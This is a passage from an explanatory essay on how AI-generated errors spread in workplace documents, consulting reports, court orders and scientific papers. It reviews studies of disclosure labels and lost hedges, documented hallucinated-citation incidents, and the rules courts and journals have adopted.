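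Of the participants shown the AI label, 95 percent believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.1 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one is still possible. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced persuasion by about three points compared with the human label.

Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers had none to catch. A label could still make people read a faulty argument more carefully, even if it doesn't make a sound one less persuasive.

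Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested that possibility and found the reverse. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight social media posts about food safety and disease from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written four accurate posts from articles on an official site that debunks rumours, and four false ones from the rumours themselves. Any post could appear with a red notice saying that its content "was detected as being generated by AI".

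The notice lowered the rating of accurate posts by an estimated 0.2 points and raised the rating of false posts by an estimated 0.7. People rated accurate posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones without the notice, but rated the two about equally with it.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes a false post that sounds factual more credible, while an accurate explanation loses the authority of a human expert. They also think favourable attitudes towards AI in China may have contributed. In their data, the notice still made false posts about food more credible to people with more negative attitudes to AI, but by a smaller amount.

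The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone designs labels around it. The study used only eight posts on two topics, and the effect on false posts seems to have been much stronger for food than for disease. Lin and Zhang also selected false posts that readers in a pilot test rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Those posts were less convincing than the memo's subtle errors, and a label can add less credibility to a claim that readers already believe.

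In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They call this the transparency penalty. By contrast, *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) cites three experiments on AI-generated science texts in which the type of disclaimer had no consistent effect on credibility.

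The experiments measured different outcomes, including whether people supported a policy and whether they believed a headline was accurate. They also worded their labels differently, and "an expert AI model" is more flattering than a red notice. Either difference could explain part of the conflict between their results.

All of these labels also leave out something the recipient needs to know. "A model drafted this" tells the director about *p*, the share of claims that were true at the start, but not about *q*, the chance that the analyst checked them. Suppose he would expect 98 percent of the claims in a draft of her own to be true, compared with 90 percent in a model's draft. If a check still removes 90 percent of the false claims it covers, the formula gives these results:

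| What the director believes | False claims he expects |
|---|---|
| She wrote the memo and very probably checked it (*q* = 0.9) | 0.4% |
| A model wrote it and she very probably checked it (*q* = 0.9) | 2.1% |
| She wrote it and probably didn't check it (*q* = 0.1) | 1.8% |
| A model wrote it and she probably didn't check it (*q* = 0.1) | 9.2% |

If the last row is true, a label that only names the model would raise his estimate from 0.4 to 2.1 percent. Learning only that she probably didn't check would raise it to 1.8 percent. Learning both would raise it to 9.2 percent. A note that ChatGPT drafted the memo, with a list of the claims she checked, would give him both facts.

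Zhang and colleagues propose replacing statements about a text's authorship with a display of how much evidence supports it. In their test with 81 people, participants did not measurably distinguish true summaries from fabricated ones without any signal. With the display, they rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the fabricated ones.

The display in that test was always right because the researchers had matched it to summaries they knew to be true or false, so participants only had to believe it. When Zhang and colleagues tried their automatic scoring method on 200 real model answers, it scored 0.54 for telling hallucinations from correct answers, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The amount of evidence found by web search was no better than chance on its own, since a search can find many pages that support a popular mistake. The analyst's note is cruder, but in it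 she reports something she actually did.

### Why a sender might keep quiet

A sender who discloses using AI may immediately lose some of the recipient's trust. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* asked 1,276 adults to rate a physician. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the physician was said to use it. Ratings of competence and willingness to make an appointment also fell. Ratings didn't differ significantly between physicians who used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, so people seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to what it did.

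Not disclosing the use of a model harms the sender only if somebody finds out. Suppose that being caught would damage the analyst's standing ten times as much as admitting it up front. If she considers only her own interests, she does better to disclose only if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent. Subtle errors seldom expose anyone, so the chance may well be lower.

Disclosing the use of a model can also make careful senders less trusted than careless ones. If one analyst checks every claim and mentions the model, while another checks nothing and doesn't mention it, the director may well trust the second memo more. When recipients can't see who checked, careful senders can regain the trust they lose through disclosure only if they describe their checks and are believed. The physicians in the experiment didn't describe any checks, so doing so might still help.

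These arguments are about incentives, and none of the experiments observed senders deciding whether to disclose. Some people will disclose because they think it is right or because their employer requires it.

The penalty may also apply more to the sender than to her claims. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave participants identical advice on a moral question, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, ChatGPT was rated lower for moral authority (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but its advice was rated more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, so it could exaggerate the difference in plausibility. Gallegos and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because their AI label barely changed how persuasive the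 message was. Reis and colleagues' results don't, because their participants found the medical advice itself less reliable.

If disclosure mainly harms the sender, it does little good for anyone. The analyst loses standing when she mentions the model, and the director still believes the false claim about attendance.

### Hedges lost along the way

A sender can also create an error by dropping the hedge from a claim that was true only with it. The formula doesn't account for this, because it covers only errors that she removes or leaves in place.

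Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured this kind of loss in a version of the children's game of telephone. They gave a text to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated each chain 100 times, with no people involved.

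One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. By the end, it had shrunk to about 50 words, and on average fewer than nine of its 26 tracked details survived, though the city's name always did. About half of the hedges were gone after one retelling, and quotations and percentages disappeared almost as fast. A final request to present the text to a human reader restored almost nothing.

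Passing a text along a chain can also make it less confident. Another test started with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, which gave the same facts in wording that ranged from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative versions became more assertive, the most assertive ones became less so, and all of them ended near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. A reader at the end of the chain could hardly tell from the wording whether the original author had been guessing or certain.

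Human readers preferred the results. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the originals or the versions that had passed through 100 steps and the final rewriting. These are the average ratings of two of the sweetener texts, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Original | After the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative text: credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Tentative text: would share | 3.19 | 4.20 |
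| Assertive text: credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive text: would share | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Both originals were oddly written. One was full of phrases such as "might be considered by some" and the other of claims to "biological certainty", so some of the improvement may only show that people dislike extremes. Readers were also no more willing to use sweeteners themselves, so they may have found the text more credible without being more persuaded by it.

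Readers of the original news article answered 81 percent of factual questions about it correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed version. Only 1 percent of these later readers could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. They noticed that they had less information, but they supported the project about as much as readers of the original did.

Ghafouri and Ferrara cite older research in which human retellings also simplified a story, lost its sources and sounded more certain with repetition, but people may not behave like these models. A person who pastes a memo into an email keeps every hedge in it, and a colleague can ask what "may have risen" means. The experiment also used a single model and an instruction that encouraged it to shorten the text.

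A more realistic danger is a short chain in which models do the rewriting. An analyst uses a model to summarise a report in a memo, the director uses one to condense the memo for the board, and a board member asks another for the main points. If each retelling drops half of the remaining hedges, three are enough to remove most of them, and each version comes from someone the next reader trusts. If someone publishes the final version, it may also end up in later models' training data.

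### What it costs to be found out

Recipients sometimes notice that a colleague has sent them a model's work, and many resent it. Researchers call the worst of it "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* describes a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time workers in the United States by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Respondents estimated that 15.4 percent of the work they received was workslop and that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with.

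About half considered colleagues who sent it less creative, capable or reliable than before, and 42 percent trusted them less. A third wanted to work with them less. The Decoder also reports that the researchers estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month.

BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that careless use of AI damages teams. The figures also depend on respondents' memories and on the contemptuous term "workslop", which people accept for a colleague's report only if they have already decided that it was bad.

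A later preprint, *Workslop*, surveyed a representative sample of 962 American desk workers and found that 52.7 percent had sent at least some workslop and 38 percent had received it from colleagues. Recipients lost an average of about 3.4 hours a month to it and considered the senders less reliable. Sending was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or didn't feel safe speaking up at work.

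More people admitted to sending workslop than reported receiving it, which is odd. Some of it may have gone to clients, and people may have counted a single lazy email of their own but not a colleague's. Recipients may also often fail to recognise workslop, in which case the surveys miss the senders whose workslop went unnoticed.

We can learn little about subtle errors from the surveys, because the respondents were describing work they could see was poor. The analyst's memo is well organised, answers the director's question and is mostly right, so the director would have no reason to call it workslop. If the analyst feared that label, she would have good reason to cut the padding and rewrite the stiff sentences, which she could do without opening a source. The memo would then look even more like her own work, but the car figure would still be wrong.

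## Errors published under trusted names, and what became of them

The invented memo reaches one director, but a consulting firm's report, a court order or a scientific paper can carry a model's errors to thousands of readers. Those readers often have little except the name on the front to judge it by. In each of the following cases, someone outside the organisation that published the errors found them.

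### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One part of the report described how companies in various countries use such systems to serve customers, and it cited 45 sources.

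GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, found the KPMG report through an automated search. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five of the report's 45 citations accurately cited real sources. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators suspect that KPMG's writers used an AI referencing tool, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase titles so consistently.

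The figure of five in 45 made the headlines, but a garbled title doesn't make a claim false. GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were meant to support. A tally of its published verdicts gives this result:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, although one of the other four may just be a misplaced footnote. Someone who checked only whether the sources existed would have accepted unsupported claims and doubted 11 supported ones.

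Some of the mismatches are easy to understand when you open the source. KPMG cited a page about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" on that page are human. KPMG also cited a 2019 press release for the claim that a Japanese railway uses AI agents to predict disruptions, but the release doesn't mention AI. In another passage, KPMG said the Austrian energy company Verbund manages household appliances through AI agents. The closest source describes Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up that works with commercial and industrial customers.

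The KPMG report's writers and reviewers could have caught these errors by opening the sources, and GPTZero suspects that nobody did. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report, which stood for almost eight months before GPTZero published its findings in June 2026. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that the Financial Times then verified the errors, and that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them.

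In response, KPMG withdrew the report from some websites, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*. It also began an internal investigation, according to Enterprise DNA's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report After Fabricated Citations Found*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. GPTZero profits from alarming findings, and it acknowledges that its tool flags any citation it can't verify online, including some sound ones. But the objections from the organisations KPMG described don't depend on GPTZero's tool.

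### Deloitte's report and other government documents

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm was embarrassed by similar errors in a report for the federal employment department. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book Rudge had never heard of, the Associated Press reported that October. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

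Rudge could spot the false book without a search because he knew his colleague's work, which the officials who published the report presumably did not. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That is reassuring only if the recommendations never depended on the missing sources, but then it is odd that the report cited them.

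*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. In one American case, AI-generated errors also went from a prosecutor's drafts into a judge's order.

### A judge's order in Georgia

After a jury in Clayton County, Georgia, convicted Hannah Payne of murder, she asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft the state's briefs against the request and the order that the judge would sign if the state won. American trial judges often ask one side to draft such an order.

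The judge denied the request on 12 September 2025. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026), the judge signed the order as Leslie had drafted it. Signing it gave a court's authority to nine citations of cases that either don't exist or don't support the point for which the order cites them. Leslie and the judge could each have caught these errors, but the judge may have assumed that Leslie had checked.

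Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, whose justices found the nine citations. At the hearing in March 2026, the chief justice asked Leslie whether the false citations had been in the order she prepared. Leslie said they had not: "I did prepare an order. That order was revised." The court demanded a written explanation on 20 March, and a week later she acknowledged using AI, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. She also reported 12 errors that the justices had not listed, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*.

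In *Payne v. State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court admonished Leslie and her office, cancelled the trial court's order and told that court to issue a new one without false citations. It also suspended her from practising before it for six months, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. The correction was unusually thorough because a higher court could compel an explanation and cancel the document, which no one can do with a consulting firm's report.

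Errors can also start in a judge's own office. Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew decisions in 2025 after the parties pointed out mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law clerk had used Perplexity to draft Wingate's order, which misquoted state law and named people uninvolved in the case. An intern had used ChatGPT to research Neals's decision, against the rules of his chambers. The clerk and the intern passed on the models' output, but the orders carried only the judges' names. Senator Chuck Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that the judges are therefore still responsible, whoever wrote the draft.

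### Invented references in scientific papers

Fictitious references in scientific papers can be counted more completely, because software can look up millions of references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), an article from a Polish technology site, gives the main results. A program compared the cited titles in 21.6 million references with the titles registered under their DOIs, the identifying numbers publishers assign to papers. It flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random 400 of these references and confirmed 85.8 percent as fictitious.

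The rate rose from 6.3 affected papers in every 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Physics had the highest rate, 25.6, and chemistry the lowest, 4.3. Most of the affected papers had one or two suspect references, but 27 papers had five or more and accounted for over a third of all the suspect references. The audit can't show that a model invented any particular reference, because authors also make mistakes.

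*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. Its cautious estimate is 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. If that figure covers only the references examined, at least 132 in every 100,000 were invented, compared with about 5 in 100,000 in Topaz's audit.

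A 25-fold difference is too large to be due to chance. The two audits cover different fields and kinds of paper, but their different methods may explain as much of the gap. Topaz's program could flag only references with a DOI, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. Neither audit shows whether the real references support the claims attached to them, so an error like the memo's false statement about school attendance would not be counted.

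Authors should catch invented references before they submit a paper, and editors and reviewers can catch them before publication. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

### How many court cases there are

The largest collection of individual incidents is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

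That number depends on which decisions Charlotin includes in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use, and he leaves out false citations that no court connected with AI.

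The number is therefore a count of decisions, and in many of them nobody was punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the copy of 10 October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A tracker with looser rules would give a higher total. For example, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed British cases.

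The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Some of the fall is probably due to delays in recording cases. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but it held only 117 cases from the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The third-quarter total may still grow as older cases are added. But a fall from 462 to about 200 is so large that some of it is probably real, and Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools.

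Other evidence suggests that newer models invent fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a retest of 20 models released since mid-2024, using prompts that had exposed problems in earlier models. The newest models rarely or never cited academic works that don't exist, though the analysis had not been peer reviewed. Topaz's audit doesn't contradict this finding, because his data end in March 2026 and he points out that many people still use older models.

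### What the record leaves out

Invented citations dominate the public record partly because they are easy to prove: looking up the case number and finding nothing is enough. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides false legal citations into five kinds. A database lookup can expose two of them, a case that doesn't exist and a name that doesn't match its number. The other three, which include altered quotations and misrepresented decisions, require someone to read the opinion.

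Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports how the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors. Of these, 53 percent were invented cases, 26 percent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. These percentages cover only the errors that people found, and the shares among all errors in the filings may differ greatly.

Suppose opponents and judges discover half of all invented cases but only a tenth of misrepresented ones. These rates are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones. For every 53 invented cases and 26 misrepresented ones on record, the filings would contain 106 invented and 260 misrepresented. Misrepresented cases would then be about two and a half times as common as invented ones, even though only about half as many are on record.

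Wrong figures, omissions and bad inferences hardly appear in such a breakdown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer will readily report a false citation but has good reason to keep silent about an argument that helps her own side. In business and government, there may be no opponent looking for errors.

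The KPMG report stated that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority and cited "KPMG research". A KPMG survey published in the same month gave 71 percent for what looks like the same question. GPTZero called the difference suspicious but allowed that it might have an innocent explanation. The tally therefore included an invented title but not the 55 percent figure, which may be wrong and which trade publications repeated.

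Of the memo's errors, Port Harlan would likewise be the easiest to put on record and the car figure one of the hardest.

Outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, but we can't conclude that internal review rarely works, because when an organisation catches a mistake before publication there is no case to report.

This limits what anyone can say about frequency. The number of incidents sets a minimum for invented citations, but it can't be turned into a rate without the number of AI-assisted documents, which nobody knows. The trend is also uncertain, because better detection would raise the count even if errors stayed the same. The count would fall if judges stopped writing about the errors, or if models stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states observed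 in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

### After publication

Published errors often outlast the document they came from. The Irish Times points out that other organisations cite consultancies' reports to justify their own positions. GPTZero got ChatGPT and Gemini to cite KPMG's report in their answers. A user who sees a chatbot cite KPMG may reasonably think that people at KPMG established the facts, when a model may have supplied them. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls errors repeated this way "secondary hallucinations".

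Corrections seldom spread as far as the errors did. Withdrawing the KPMG report didn't change the articles that had repeated it. Wingate replaced his faulty order with a correct one and removed the original from the public docket, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). He refused a request by the state's attorney general to restore it and at first called the errors "clerical". He later argued that a flawed opinion on the record would confuse people. That is a fair concern, but someone who had already copied the order would find no record of what had been wrong with it. A marked correction would have prevented confusion and kept that record.

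Some corrections introduce new errors or leave the old ones in place. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American case involving invented citations, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2026, Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt described lawyers whose corrected brief contained more invented cases.

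The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, another case Vaquill AI describes, deleted their false citations but kept the statements of law that had relied on them. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up. Deleting the citations also made the errors harder to find, because readers no longer had a source to look up. The analyst would do the same if she deleted the name of the 2021 evaluation but kept the claim that attendance rose.

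Legal databases have begun attaching warnings to decisions that cite invented authorities, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) explains. Each warning stays with the decision, so it reaches readers long after the news coverage.

### An experiment on returning errors

In October 2026, Liu tested what happens when models write articles from material that includes earlier models' articles (*When Generated Information Returns*, 2026). Liu paired each of 12 facts with a false version that changed one essential detail. One fact was that a NASA briefing took place in Washington; the false version moved it to Houston.

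For each fact, four models separately went through five rounds of writing. In every round, each model wrote two short news articles for a general audience, using 12 pieces of text. Six of these contained the false version and two the true one. After the second round, Liu split each series in two. In one half, two of the 12 pieces were the model's own articles from the previous round, while in the other half outside material of the same length took their place. There were 768 articles in all, and one of the four models, GLM, judged what each contained, including its own. These are the results for the final round, out of 96 articles in each half:

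| The article | With outside material | With returned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 |
| States the correct version as fact | 25 | 22 |

When earlier articles returned, the false claim appeared 7.3 percentage points more often, but the share of articles endorsing it fell by 8.3 points. Writers tended to change "the briefing took place in Houston" to say that most accounts place it in Houston. This wording is more cautious but still passes the city's name to the next writer.

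Liu then tried to remove the errors in a second experiment, which replaced the false detail in earlier articles with a vague phrase, such as "one location" for Houston, and changed nothing else. This made almost no difference. In one run, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, both with and without the edit. The models could still find the detail in the other material.

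The first result is less general than the averages suggest, because one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounts for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. A second judging model also found an overall increase, but by its count the other three models together repeated the claim slightly less often when their articles returned. Most articles contained the false claim in both conditions, which is unsurprising because the false accounts outnumbered the true ones three to one.

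The simulation also left out much of what affects real errors, including human readers and editors, search engines that can rank a correction above the original, and any way for a writer to look things up. The proportion of false material never fell, whereas in reality exposing a famous firm's mistake can prompt many articles that reject it. Liu measured what models wrote, not what people would believe. Still, the results show one way an error can persist even when few writers vouch for it. For KPMG, they suggest that withdrawing the report will do little while copies of its claims remain online. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots about those claims before and after a withdrawal.

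### Rules on signing and certification

Lawyers were already responsible for what they sign when ChatGPT appeared, so the court could punish the lawyers in *Mata* without creating a new duty. Many courts have still added instructions about AI. According to UNC Law Library, one American state's supreme court changed its rules in 2026 to make people who file documents verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that authorities are accurately cited matters more for subtle errors, because it requires someone to read the case.

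Courts disagree about whether certificates about AI are worthwhile. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered requiring one with every filing and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, imposed a certificate requirement for two years, but only on a firm it had just sanctioned. Vaquill AI's summary of these decisions also indicates that lawyers who admit the problem promptly can expect lighter penalties. This gives lawyers more reason to be honest once an error is discovered, but no reason to report one that nobody has noticed.

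Judges have changed their own procedures too. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft opinion and a printed copy of each case it cites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. The printout is a better safeguard than a signature because an invented case can't be printed from a legal database, though it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the case.

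The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has said since 2023 that a chatbot can't be an author and that human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including the references. Invented references have become more common since then, so making authors responsible has not been enough on its own. Topaz and colleagues propose automatic checks of reference lists, which journals could run before peer review.

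There is little evidence that any of these rules reduced errors. Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that false citations kept appearing despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. But AI use was growing at the same time, so the number of bad filings could have risen even if the rules made each filing prepared with AI less likely to contain errors. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

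The fall in court cases during 2026 doesn't prove that the rules work either, because the models improved over the same months. A fair test would compare courts that adopted a certificate with similar courts that did not, before and after the change. Researchers would also have to check a random sample of filings against the cases they cite. Otherwise the rules could appear to work even if lawyers removed invented citations but continued to misdescribe real ones.
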